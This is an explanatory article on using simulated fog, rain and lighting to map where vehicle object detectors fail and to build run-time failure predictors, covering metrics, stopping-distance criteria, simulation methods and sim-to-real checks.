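# Predicting when perception models fail, using simulated environmental conditions

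## What is predicted and why simulation is used

A perception model is a learned model that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as the class and position of objects in a camera image. Cars, drones and aircraft use these models to find other vehicles, people, signs and runways. The models' performance depends on environmental parameters, which are measurable properties of the surroundings that affect the image, such as visibility in fog, rain rate, sun angle or distance to the object. Engineers want to know in advance at which parameter values a given model fails. They also want a warning when the model is probably failing during operation, when nobody can check its output against the truth. One way to get both is to simulate the same scenes under many conditions, record where performance drops below what the task needs, and build the warning component from that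 record.

### What an object detector outputs

Most of the work concerns object detectors, one kind of perception model. For each object it finds in an image, a detector outputs a rectangle (the bounding box), a class such as "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Suppose a camera behind a windscreen takes a picture of a foggy road with four cars on it, at 15, 30, 50 and 80 metres. The detector might output boxes of class "car" on the nearest car (with a score of 0.94), a road sign (0.55) and the car at 30 metres (0.41). It outputs no boxes for the other two cars because the fog hides them.

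Grading this output requires ground truth, a record of where the cars really are, usually in the form of boxes drawn by hand. An evaluation program compares each detected box with the ground-truth boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 80 high, and one is shifted 20 pixels to the side, they share 6,400 pixels and together cover 9,600, so their IoU is 0.67. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies runway detection during landing, reports that most evaluations accept a match from 0.5 upwards. It requires 0.7 for the runway, which the boxes in this example would not reach, because a safety-critical task can need a more exact position.

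A detected box that matches a real object is a true positive, a box that matches nothing is a false positive, and a real object without a box is a false negative, or miss. Precision is the share of boxes that match a real object, which is 2 out of 3 in the foggy picture. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, which is 2 out of 4. Both depend on the confidence threshold, below which the system discards boxes. At a threshold of 0.5, it discards the box for the car at 30 metres, so precision falls to 1/2 and recall to 1/4.

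Average precision (AP) doesn't require choosing a score threshold. The evaluator ranks the boxes from highest to lowest score, plots precision against recall while moving down the list, and takes the area under the curve. In the example, that area is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2/3, or about 0.42. mAP is the mean AP over all classes, and mAP50 is mAP when a match requires an IoU of at least 0.5.

But a deployed detector runs at one threshold, and AP doesn't show how many objects it misses there. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a study still in progress, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used clear daytime images to set a YOLO detector's threshold so that it missed at most 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold brought the night misses back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. *LFA* (2026), a paper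 on detecting failures at run time, does not use mAP to measure failure because averaging over classes can also mask individual missed objects.

### How one score hides a failure

Imagine a detector that finds 95% of objects in clear weather and 50% in dense fog. If 4% of the objects in the test set are in fog, its overall recall is

0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.932.

A reader of the test report sees 93% and has no reason to suspect that the detector misses every second object in fog.

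Fog can make up far less than four per cent of a dataset. For BDD100K, a large public collection of driving images, *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) lists 130 foggy images across day, twilight and night among 69,863 training images, and 13 among 10,000 validation images. If the foggy validation images contain about as many objects as the others, missing every object in fog would lower a detector's overall recall on the validation set by only 0.12 percentage points.

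Testing each condition separately reveals such failures. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, which contains real images of fog, rain, snow and darkness. At night, mAP50 fell by 50 to 63%, but the loss varied by class. For Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, recall fell from 0.81 to 0.69 on cars and from 0.58 to 0.25 on buses. In fog, however, no detector lost more than 3%.

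There is too little evidence here to conclude that fog is harmless. The "fog" subset has 490 images containing 23 buses, and its label doesn't give visibility in metres. BDD100K and ACDC also differ in more than the weather, so a difference in score between them can't be attributed to weather alone. A useful test must express the condition as a number and keep everything else the same.

### Maps, boundaries and predictors

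A performance map is a function, estimated from tests, that gives the model's expected performance at each combination of environmental parameters. The usual single recall figure is the sum of *p(c)* × *m(c)* over all combinations *c* (two in the fog example), where *m(c)* is the performance at *c* and *p(c)* is the share of test objects that fall under *c*.

Reading a map requires a failure criterion, which is a rule derived from the task for deciding when the output is not good enough. The performance boundary is the set of parameter values at which the map crosses that criterion. For example, if the task requires a recall of 0.80, and recall falls steadily from 0.95 at 500 metres of visibility to 0.50 at 50 metres, the boundary is a single visibility between the two. If the sun's angle is added as a second parameter, the boundary becomes a curve.

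Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model or predictor was built on and the data it receives in use. Some shifts alter only the shares *p(c)*. If the imaginary detector is moved to a valley where 40% of the objects are in fog, its recall drops from 93% to 77%, although the map is unchanged. A new camera or an unfamiliar kind of fog can alter the map itself, which is worse because the old test results then no longer describe the model's performance. Dario and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, a change in how things look (weather, lighting, sensor), from semantic shift, a change in what is there, such as a new class of object.

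The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is specified to operate. For the runway detector, it includes a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, clear daylight, and no fog or rain. The conditions in which a model actually performs well have to be measured, and they may differ from the ODD. A model can fail inside its ODD on images much like those it was trained on, and it can perform well on images unlike any of them. Checking that the weather is within the ODD is therefore useful but not enough to predict performance.

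A run-time predictor makes that prediction by estimating, during operation and without ground truth, how well the perception model is performing. A condition-based predictor takes measured or estimated environmental parameters as input and can be as simple as a look-up in the performance map. It cannot respond to a dirty lens unless one of its parameters represents dirt. An image-based predictor takes the image, or the perception model's internal activations or outputs. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) is an early example, in which a classifier trained on a detector's activations flags the frames where mAP falls below a critical value. Such a predictor can respond to the dirty lens, but it is trained on a finite set of images and is therefore also vulnerable to distribution shift.

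### Why the confidence score is not enough

Low confidence scores, which the detector attaches to every box, have predicted its failures poorly. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested them on a detector that uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The aim was to flag frames in which the detector had missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead, and the lower a frame's highest score, the stronger the warning. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad frame gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen good one; guessing gives 0.5. The confidence score reached 0.436, worse than guessing. They think the likely reason is that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and among many objects some will score high. Rahman and colleagues had used the mean score of the confident boxes and got an AUROC of 0.32 on one set of driving images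 and 0.65 on another.

One problem is that a detector's confidence scores can be wrong. In a well-calibrated detector, 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. Mahin and colleagues grouped boxes by score and averaged the gap between the score and the fraction of boxes that were correct. For DETR, a transformer-based detector, the average gap was 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night.

Calibration error stayed below 0.03 for the three YOLO detectors in every condition, but it is computed only from the boxes a detector outputs, so it does not reflect missed objects. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, a missed detection has no confidence attached to it. Taylor and colleagues write that "a miss leaves no trace at run time". Night, which caused the largest loss of accuracy of any condition, lowered YOLO11m's recall on pedestrians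 from 0.55 to 0.36, while its precision barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.74.

That holds for the boxes a detector outputs, but less so for what happens inside it. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026), a paper on finding drones with an event camera (a sensor that records changes in brightness), traced 15,215 misses to their causes. The detector had produced a suitable box but scored it below the reporting threshold in 67.6% of them, and had no overlapping candidate in only 2.0%. Misses therefore often leave a trace inside the detector, which image-based predictors try to use. The trace is faint because many false boxes also score just below the threshold, as the 117 false alarms per image at night suggest.

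### What simulation offers

The program that draws a simulated scene stores the position of every object, so it can produce the ground truth along with the image. This saves labour, but in fog it matters more that people cannot reliably draw boxes around objects they cannot see clearly. Real fog images also usually have no record of visibility. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) cites the labelling difficulty and the missing visibility records as reasons for adding computed fog to real, already labelled clear-weather scenes, at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres.

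Simulation also lets researchers change one parameter while keeping everything else fixed. The data set *FogDrive* (2026) contains 132,996 frames from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and provides the camera images in one clean and three foggy versions. If a detector finds a car in the clean image but misses it in a foggy version of the same frame, the fog is the cause. Researchers can also vary several parameters together. For *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues sent a simulated car towards the same stop sign at the same speed in 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and obstruction.

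Simulation is also used for conditions that are rare or too dangerous to stage. Only 53 of the 79,863 images in BDD100K's training and validation sets show fog in daytime, so at that rate a team would have to collect about 1.5 million images to get a thousand like them. A simulator can produce a thousand on demand and put a pedestrian in front of the car if the test requires one. Simulated images are useful only to the extent that they resemble real ones, and the usual objection to the method is the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference in a model's performance on the two.

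### Early history

The idea is older than learned detectors. In the 1990s, computer vision researchers developed an approach they called performance characterisation. They treated a vision algorithm as a statistical estimator and studied how its errors depend on the input, on disturbances of the input and on the algorithm's settings. In *Model Validation for Vision Systems via Graphics Simulation*, Veeravasarapu, Hota and colleagues (2015) applied this approach using computer graphics. They wrote performance as *E* = *f*(*θ*<sub>W</sub>, *θ*<sub>V</sub>), where *θ*<sub>W</sub> stands for the context (light, weather, geometry) and *θ*<sub>V</sub> for the settings of the vision system. With the settings held fixed, this function is a performance map. They estimated the function from rendered scenes.

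Researchers disagreed about whether graphics were good enough for this purpose. A companion paper, *Simulations for Validation of Vision Systems* (2015), reviews the findings up to then. A 2008 study with very basic shading found synthetic images useless for training systems that estimate motion and depth, whereas a 2011 study with a photo-realistic city ranked competing image features in the same order as real images did. The paper attributes the difference to the fidelity of the simulation and to the question being asked, since errors that make a measured value wrong can leave a ranking unchanged.

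Its own experiment partly supports this. It tested an assumption common in video surveillance, that a change of light preserves the order of brightness within a small patch of the image, and used rank correlation to measure how well the order held. The correlation was 0.67 in simulation and 0.65 in real video for daylight, 0.46 and 0.54 for fog, and 0.24 and 0.26 for night, so the simulation ranked these three conditions correctly and came fairly close to the real values. At the edges of shadows, however, the simulated value was 0.09 and the real one 0.60. Renderers have improved a great deal since, and the methods tested are now mostly neural networks, but engineers still have to check simulated results for each condition separately.

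### The order of the work

Engineers building a predictor start from the task, which determines what counts as failure and which conditions are worth varying. They then generate simulated images and compare them with real ones. Because they can't test every combination of conditions, they choose which to test, then map the results to find the boundary between conditions where the model works and those where it fails. They use this map, or the images behind it, to build the run-time predictor, and test it under distribution shift. Finally, they decide what the vehicle or its driver should do when a warning arrives, which is the step at issue in the US investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings.

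## Defining failure and choosing the conditions to vary

When a vehicle has to stop for an object, the detector fails if it does not find the object before the object is within braking distance.

### Working out the required distance

Vassilev and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calculated that room for their car approaching a stop sign. The car covers a reaction distance before the brakes act, and then a braking distance:

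reaction distance = *s* × *r* / 3.6

braking distance = *s*² / (250 × *f*)

Here *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. Both distances are in metres. At 48.29 km/h (30 mph) and a reaction time of one second, the car travels 13.4 metres before it starts to brake. On dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) it needs another 12.4 metres to stop, and the study gives the total as 25.84 metres. On wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25) the braking distance triples and the total is 50.72 metres.

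Rain lengthens a car's stopping distance and shortens the distance at which its detector finds obstacles. Suppose the detector finds a stopped car at 60 metres in dry weather and 45 metres in rain, while the stopping distance is 26 metres in dry weather and 51 metres in rain. Detection distance falls by a quarter, but the margin over the stopping distance falls from 34 metres to minus 6, so in rain the car can't stop in time.

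Solving the same equations for speed shows that detecting the sign at 25.84 metres is good enough at 48 km/h on a dry road, but only up to about 32 km/h on a wet one. The performance boundary moves with speed and friction even when the detection distance stays the same.

The result is only as reliable as its assumptions. Vassilev and colleagues give a friction range of 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt, which gives stopping distances from 29 to 107 metres. They describe the calculation as one for a comfortable stop, but a friction of 0.75 implies hard braking, at more than 7 m/s². In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) take 8 m/s² as a car's maximum deceleration and 1 m/s² as comfortable. At 1 m/s², a car needs 112.5 metres to brake to a stop from 54 km/h.

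*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses a more cautious formula for a robot vehicle with an emergency brake. The formula assumes the vehicle is still accelerating during its reaction time and then brakes at only 5 m/s². With the paper's values, the required distance at 50 km/h is 40 metres, whereas the NIST equations give 27 metres on a dry road. A boundary is hard to interpret unless the tester states these assumptions with it.

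### What each criterion leaves out

The most direct failure criterion is recall at the required distance. For example, the detector might have to find 99% of stopped cars 51 metres ahead. Engineers can compute recall from single images, which suits a performance map. But it ignores false detections, which can make a car brake for nothing, and it counts any box that overlaps the object enough as correct. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that measures such as intersection over union (IoU) treat many kinds of position error alike. If a detector places a 4.5-metre car one metre too near or one metre too far away, the IoU along the road is 0.64 either way, although only the second error makes the gap look longer than it is.

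Per-frame mAP reflects false detections and badly placed boxes as well as misses. Rahman and colleagues set their critical value at a chosen percentile of the detector's own scores on an evaluation set. At the 20th percentile, a fifth of those frames count as failures however good the detector is. This separates the detector's worse frames from its better ones but doesn't establish whether either group is good enough to drive on.

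mAP also gives no weight to danger. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares it with a score designed to reflect safety. The two mostly followed the same trend, but for Faster R-CNN on KITTI, a collection of driving images, the safety score was much lower. The opposite error also occurs, because mAP penalises a detector for missing distant objects that don't matter yet. In *EPSM* (2025), the detector found most objects in a set of simulated accidents, yet its safety score ranged from 0.02 to 1.00, because some of the objects it missed were highly critical. One remedy is to count only the objects that matter. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) bases its failure label on missed safety-critical objects alone, which in its experiments means people.

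Missing an object in a single frame rarely causes an accident, so some criteria count misses over time. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a car approaching a stopped one. After nine consecutive misses, the tracker (the software that follows objects from frame to frame) loses the stopped car, and five more misses lead to a crash. At the 40 km/h and 10 frames per second the paper assumes elsewhere, the car travels 15.6 metres in those fourteen frames, or 1.4 seconds.

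Such a criterion needs image sequences, but their data set consisted of single images, so their safety calculation assumed that every missed stopped car leads to a crash. With a stopped car every 500 metres and a miss rate of 23%, that means a crash every 2.2 kilometres, which is far too pessimistic. Treating the frames as independent would be a more dangerous mistake. It would put the probability of fourteen misses in a row at about one in a billion, but the real probability is much higher because fog that hides a car in one frame will usually hide it in the next.

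Counting consecutive misses also overlooks scattered ones. Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled a car that brakes gently from 54 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, and interrupted the braking as missed detections might. No collision could occur if the interruptions took up fewer than 19 of the 150 time steps, or about two seconds in total, however they were spread. Beyond that, the outcome also depended on when the interruptions happened. One badly timed interruption of 2.39 seconds led to the same impact speed, 6 m/s, as two that together lasted four seconds.

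Some perception models estimate a quantity rather than detect objects. For example, a model that guides an aircraft along a taxiway may output the distance from the centreline. Failure is then an error above a limit in metres, which depends on how much room the wheels have. A limit on the size of the error in each frame ignores its direction. If the estimate is always one metre off to the left, the controller steers the aircraft off the line, whereas errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel out.

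Testers can also simulate the whole vehicle and record whether it stops safely. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, did this for a locomotive in a virtual copy of a Munich freight yard, with cubes as obstacles. In some runs, the software detected a cube beside the track, but the locomotive stopped for it because the digital map described the curve too coarsely. In another run, with no obstacles, the locomotive failed to stop at its destination because the software had no function to stop there. Obstacle detection caused neither failure, so a predictor trained on whether the vehicle stopped safely would learn to predict failures that don't come from perception.

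Vassilev and colleagues required the mean confidence of five detectors to reach 0.75 before the car came within stopping distance, and then to stay at or above that level. They counted scores below 0.20 as zero, so at least four of the five detectors had to find the sign. This criterion measures agreement between detectors more than the performance of any one of them. They don't offer 0.75 as a general safety standard.

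### Where the list of conditions comes from

Once they have a criterion, engineers list the conditions that might push the detector below it. A taxonomy for describing ODDs is a convenient start. ISO 34503, an international standard for automated driving, and the earlier British specification BSI PAS 1883 both use three main groups: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other road users. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that ISO 34503 also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. The target domain shows how often each condition occurs, which a tester needs to turn a map into an overall figure.

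But a taxonomy doesn't show which of its entries harm a particular system. Under ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking down, engineers start from the harm and look for a limitation of the system and the triggering condition that activates it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The triggering condition is a slower vehicle ahead on a curved road, and the radar detects it late. The standard suggests systems-theoretic process analysis as one way to find such conditions, as *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) describes. Engineers can then use these conditions as test scenarios, which *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated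 Driving* (2021) recommends for poor weather and reflections.

Expert judgement fills in the rest. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues compiled a list from an annex of ISO 21448 and a BSI standard, then discussed with specialists how each entry could affect the robot's sensing, decisions or braking. Three of the results were:

| Condition | Definition | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | visibility below 0.5 km and precipitation above 5 mm/h | LiDAR range shrinks and the robot brakes too late |
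| Heavy fog | visibility below 0.2 km | the robot takes fog for an obstacle and brakes for nothing |
| Heavy rain | precipitation above 7.6 mm/h | the robot needs more room to stop than the formula allows |

These definitions indicate what to test, but they aren't performance boundaries. The robot needs to detect an obstacle at about 40 metres, so visibility just under 500 metres may not impair detection.

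Schäfer and Cichon began with as few parameters as possible. They fixed the weather as clear and the time as between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., and varied only the size and position of the obstacle, a cube. Its size ranged from 0.5 metres, the smallest object the locomotive's software must detect, to 3 metres, roughly the size of a freight wagon. The software detected the small cubes but failed on those of about two metres and more. Testing only the small cubes, which one would expect to be harder to detect, would have missed these failures.

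### Three tests for each parameter

The first test for choosing a parameter to vary is whether it changes the model's performance. In the NIST study, a first round tried three values of each weather parameter and singled out fog density and the height of the sun. A second round varied the conditions more finely. Broad labels such as "snowy" or "overcast" can be a poor guide to which conditions affect performance. Salvi and colleagues derived an operational design domain (ODD) for a YOLO detector from real images, and it included snowy city streets by day but excluded some overcast ones with particular values of brightness and contrast.

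Some parameters affect only the failure criterion. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that road friction affects whether a failure to brake ends in a crash but does not change the camera image. Friction therefore belongs in the stopping-distance calculation and does not need to be rendered.

Next, engineers should check that the simulator can reproduce the parameter's effect. Vassilev and colleagues note that CARLA simplifies weather and that its cameras give fairly sharp images at high speed, when a real camera's images would blur. If they had varied speed, the required distance would have grown while the images stayed sharp, and the detectors would have looked better at high speed than they are.

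The third test is whether the deployed system can measure the parameter, because a condition-based predictor needs its value as an input. A vehicle can calculate the sun's angle from the time, its position and its heading, and sensors can estimate rain and visibility. But if the vehicle hasn't detected a stop sign, it can't measure how much of the sign a parked ambulance is hiding.

The same problem affects distance, which has a large influence on detection, because a car can't measure the distance to an object it hasn't detected. It can instead calculate its stopping distance from its speed and an assumed value for friction, then look up the performance map at that distance. If the stopping distance is 51 metres, the predictor estimates whether the detector would find a sign 51 metres ahead in the present rain. Parameters without such a substitute are still worth varying in simulation, because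 engineers can average over them, or use the worst value if they want a cautious map.

### Common mistakes

Many simulator settings have no physical unit. In CARLA, cloud, rain and fog run from 0 to 100%, and Vassilev and colleagues report fog densities of 33.33% and 66.67%. Comparing these with readings from a visibility sensor in metres, or with a definition of heavy fog as visibility below 200 metres, requires first measuring the visibility in the simulated scene. Settings with physical units also need checking. In one run, Vassilev and colleagues place the sun at −10° directly ahead of the car and describe the result as intense glare, although a real sun ten degrees below the horizon can't shine into a camera.

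Testers also tend to vary parameters independently even when they go together in reality. The first round of the NIST study covered all 243 combinations of five weather parameters at three values each, and 54 of these combine rain with a cloudless sky. Varying parameters independently helps separate the effect of rain from that of cloud, but impossible combinations use up simulation time and distort any average that includes them.

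Dependence between conditions also affects estimates of how often a dangerous combination occurs. If there is fog in 2% of driving hours and a low sun in 20%, multiplying the two gives 0.4%. But if half the fog comes around dawn and dusk, when the sun is low, the true figure is 1%. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that ISO 21448 requires engineers to take such dependence into account.

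The most serious mistake is to leave out a condition that affects the result. Vassilev and colleagues applied a dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 metres to every simulated run, including those in heavy rain. They fixed the distance to compare the detectors' sensitivity, but this makes the boundary between passing and failing too generous. A run passes if the detectors become confident at 30 metres, although by the study's equations a car on wet asphalt needs 50.72 metres to stop. Adding the rain rate as a parameter solves only part of the problem, because roads stay wet after the rain has stopped. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues propose that their robot recognise rain and assume weaker braking. Halving the assumed braking from 5 to 2.5 m/s² would raise its required distance from 40 to 65 metres.

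A dirty lens is easy to forget because it has no obvious place among the three main groups of ISO 34503. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) provides a better place for it in aviation by adding a group of system health parameters, which covers gradual deterioration and failed sensors. The effect of an omission also depends on how the ODD is written. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in ASAM OpenODD, an industry format for machine-readable ODDs. A restrictive definition excludes any condition it doesn't list, while a permissive one includes it. A car with mud on its camera is therefore still inside its ODD if the definition is permissive and doesn't list the state of the lens.

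## Making the simulated images and checking them against real ones

Once engineers have chosen the conditions, they need labelled images of each one. They can render the whole scene in a game engine, add an effect to a real photograph, calculate the path of light through the lens to the sensor, use a generative model to alter a photograph, or put a real camera in a hall with artificial fog or rain.

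### How each method works

A game engine gives the engineer control over everything in the scene, from the position of each car to the height of the sun. CARLA renders roads, AirSim simulates both drones and cars, and X-Plane, a flight simulator, provides views of runways and taxiways. The labels come from the object positions stored in the simulator, so they need cleaning to remove objects the camera can't see, such as a car hidden behind a lorry. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) calls these labels "ghost boxes" and removes them by comparing each CARLA image, pixel by pixel, with a segmentation image that shows which kind of object each pixel belongs to.

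Game engines are weakest at simulating weather. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a road junction in Eindhoven in the Unity engine. They imitated rain by adjusting how the ground reflects light, and added a glow around bright lights at night. The rainy images looked realistic to them, but the simulated rain hardly changed their detectors' scores.

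Adding an effect to a real photograph leaves the street, the cars and the camera noise as they were, and the original labels still apply. But the engineer controls only the effect, so a sunny street with computed fog keeps its hard shadows and dry road, and the cars' lights are still off. A label may also mark a car that the fog now hides completely, so testers have to decide whether a model that misses it has failed.

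Physically based simulation models the light from a scene and how a camera records it. In *Using Simulation to Quantify the Performance of Automotive Perception Systems*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2023) calculated the light leaving a scene at each wavelength, traced it through a lens, and calculated the electrons it would produce in each pixel of a sensor, including noise. They simulated 300 rural scenes, each with one car 25 to 200 metres away, and tested 13 virtual cameras. The labels come from the scene description, as in a game engine.

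The extra effort can expose failures that begin in the camera. When Liu and colleagues raised the light level, detection at 150 metres did not improve steadily, because the automatic exposure had overexposed some images. But they used ideal lenses and did not simulate motion, rain or fog. They also say lens flare, which is important at night, is difficult to model.

Generative models can change the weather in an image according to a written instruction. The 2025 study that removes ghost boxes uses one such model, Instruct Pix2Pix, on both CARLA and real images. The original labels remain valid only if the model leaves the objects where they were. A generative model can also start from the labels. Fokkinga and colleagues report that Rosenzweig and colleagues used one in 2021 to draw street scenes from label maps.

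Generative models are hard to use for a performance map because a written instruction doesn't set the visibility in metres. In *Worsening Perception*, Fursa, Fandi and colleagues (2021) raised a related objection, that the models of their time could not easily produce a kind or severity of weather missing from their training images. These models have improved greatly since then, but an image still needs a measured value before it can be placed on a map.

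In a fog or rain hall, real water scatters light in front of a real sensor. Engineers know where they put the dummies and target cars, and they usually draw the bounding boxes by hand. However, the halls are small, and the water may not behave like natural fog or rain.

### The fog formula

Fog is the easiest kind of weather to compute. The standard formula goes back to the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder in the 1920s:

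observed = scene × *t* + airlight × (1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βd*)

"Scene" is the brightness the camera would record in clear air, and "airlight" is the brightness of the fog itself. *t* is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera from *d* metres away, and *β* measures the fog's density. By convention, visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, visibility is about 3/*β*.

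A visibility of 150 metres gives *β* = 0.02. In the NIST study, the stopping distance on a dry road is 25.84 metres. At that distance, *t* is exp(−0.517), so about 60% of the contrast remains. At 50.72 metres, the stopping distance on a wet road, 36% remains.

Suppose a dark car has a brightness of 40 on a scale from 0 to 255, the road around it 100 and the fog 200. In clear air, the car and the road differ by 60. At 25.84 metres in this fog, the camera records 105 for the car and 140 for the road, a difference of about 36. At 50.72 metres, it records 142 and 164, a difference of 22.

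An engineer can also use the formula to calibrate a simulator whose fog setting has no unit, by placing a black and white target at a known distance and measuring how much of its contrast is left. If half remains at 30 metres, *β* is ln 2 / 30, or 0.023, and the visibility is about 130 metres.

The formula needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows. A simulator stores that distance, but for a real photograph someone has to measure or estimate it. If a car 50.72 metres away is estimated to be 61 metres away, the computed fog leaves 30% of its contrast instead of 36%. The airlight needs an estimate too. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) examines both estimates in its own fog program. There is no widely accepted numerical measure of realism for fog in driving images, so the study had people judge how realistic the images look and separately tested how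 useful they are for object detection.

The formula assumes that the fog is uniform and evenly lit. At night, a car's headlights brighten the fog directly in front of it, so a single airlight value no longer describes the image. The formula also predicts only the loss of contrast, so finding out whether a detector still finds the car at 36% requires running the detector.

### Converting artificial rain to real rain

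Rain is harder to describe with one number, because the same amount of water can fall as many small drops or a few large ones. The amount that falls at a test site may also differ from the setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from two European sites. At CARISSMA in Germany, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. At PAVIN in France, settings of 17 and 175 mm/h produced 19 and 139 mm/h. If a detector starts to fail at a setting of 50 mm/h at CARISSMA, its performance map should show the boundary at about 31 mm/h.

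Xia and colleagues also describe an earlier LiDAR test in which the sensor's view of a target worsened with heavier artificial rain but partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The testers had changed the nozzles between settings, which altered the drops and where they fell.

To convert a setting to an equivalent natural rain rate, Xia and colleagues measured the rain at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 metre area under three nozzles. At each point, a laser instrument counted the drops by size and falling speed. The researchers compared each count with the average count for natural rain at a similar rate, taken from more than 10,000 one-minute records they had collected over a year in Zhengzhou. This gave each point a realism score, where 1 is a perfect match.

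The equivalent rate for a path through the rain is the average of the rates along it, weighted by realism. If one point has a rain rate of 8 mm/h and a realism of 0.6, and another has 16 mm/h and a realism of 0.2, the equivalent rate is (0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 16) / 0.8 = 10 mm/h, whereas the plain average is 12 mm/h.

The method attaches an uncertainty band to this rate, based on the variation along the path. The band widens if realism is low. It also widens if LiDAR readings of a dummy 20 metres away fall outside the range in the team's 728 recordings of natural rain.

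Xia and colleagues assessed six paths, all at the "drizzle" setting. The average rainfall rate ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h across the paths, and on five of them it exceeded 7.6 mm/h, the threshold Expósito Jiménez and colleagues use for heavy rain. Xia and colleagues preferred two paths, with equivalent rates of 11.54 ± 0.31 and 8.28 ± 0.34 mm/h and realism scores of 0.43 and 0.46. The wettest path came to 13.19 ± 1.75 mm/h, with a realism score of only 0.23. Another path had the highest realism score, 0.69, but the LiDAR recorded far more points on the dummy there than in natural rain.

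The variation between paths is a strong argument against using the nominal setting as an axis of a performance map. The conversion itself has less support, because it comes from one hall, one setting and one sensor, a LiDAR. The team chose how strongly to widen the band, so it isn't an ordinary confidence interval. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the LiDAR results can't independently confirm the method, because they are already part of the band. They did not run an object detector, so it remains open whether one would perform equally well in 11.5 mm/h of natural rain.

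### Comparing detectors on paired scenes

The most direct way to check simulated images is to recreate real scenes in simulation, run the same detector on both versions and compare the results. The copy should match the original in camera, object positions and conditions. Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO did this with a small and a large version of the YOLOv8 detector, using five driving sequences from KITTI and their simulated copies in Virtual KITTI 2.

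The real and simulated images have to be labelled the same way before their scores can be compared. In the sequence from a crowded urban area, the real images had 2,898 labelled vehicles and the simulated ones had 5,327, even after the team removed simulated boxes less than 15 pixels wide or high. The difference arose mainly because the automatic labels include vehicles that are almost completely hidden. The larger detector missed 345 vehicles in the real images and 1,681 in the simulated ones, and its AP was 0.75 on the real images and 0.63 on the simulated ones. Part of that gap comes from the labels and would remain even if the simulated images were perfect.

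Checking that images look similar can't replace this test. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range of real weather photographs. It states that this doesn't show whether models would rank the same way in natural weather. *FogDrive* compared software-defogged images with clean images of the same scenes and found that two common measures of image similarity did not track how well a detector performed. One defogging method produced images that were far from the clean ones but had strong contrast, which helps a detector.

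The choice of performance measure can also hide a difference between simulated and real results. Reway, Drechsler and colleagues (2020), in *Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving*, set up a cyclist and an oncoming car in the CARISSMA hall and copied the scene in CarMaker, a commercial driving simulator. They tested an algorithm that marks the free road in an image. The share of free road it found differed between hall and simulator by 5.9% in daylight, 8.6% at night and 335% in fog. The share of occupied area it recognised differed by only 0.6% in fog, because the algorithm marked so little road as free that it could hardly mistake occupied area for free road.

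The 335% figure needs correcting. Reway and colleagues say they used the hall as the reference, but they also report that the algorithm found no free road in some simulated frames, which suggests the simulated figure was the lower one. If so, it can't have been more than 100% below the real one. They probably calculated the percentage from the simulated figure, which would put the simulation about 77% below reality. That is still a serious error, probably because CarMaker's fog model lacked the physical parameters needed to reproduce the hall's 20-metre visibility.

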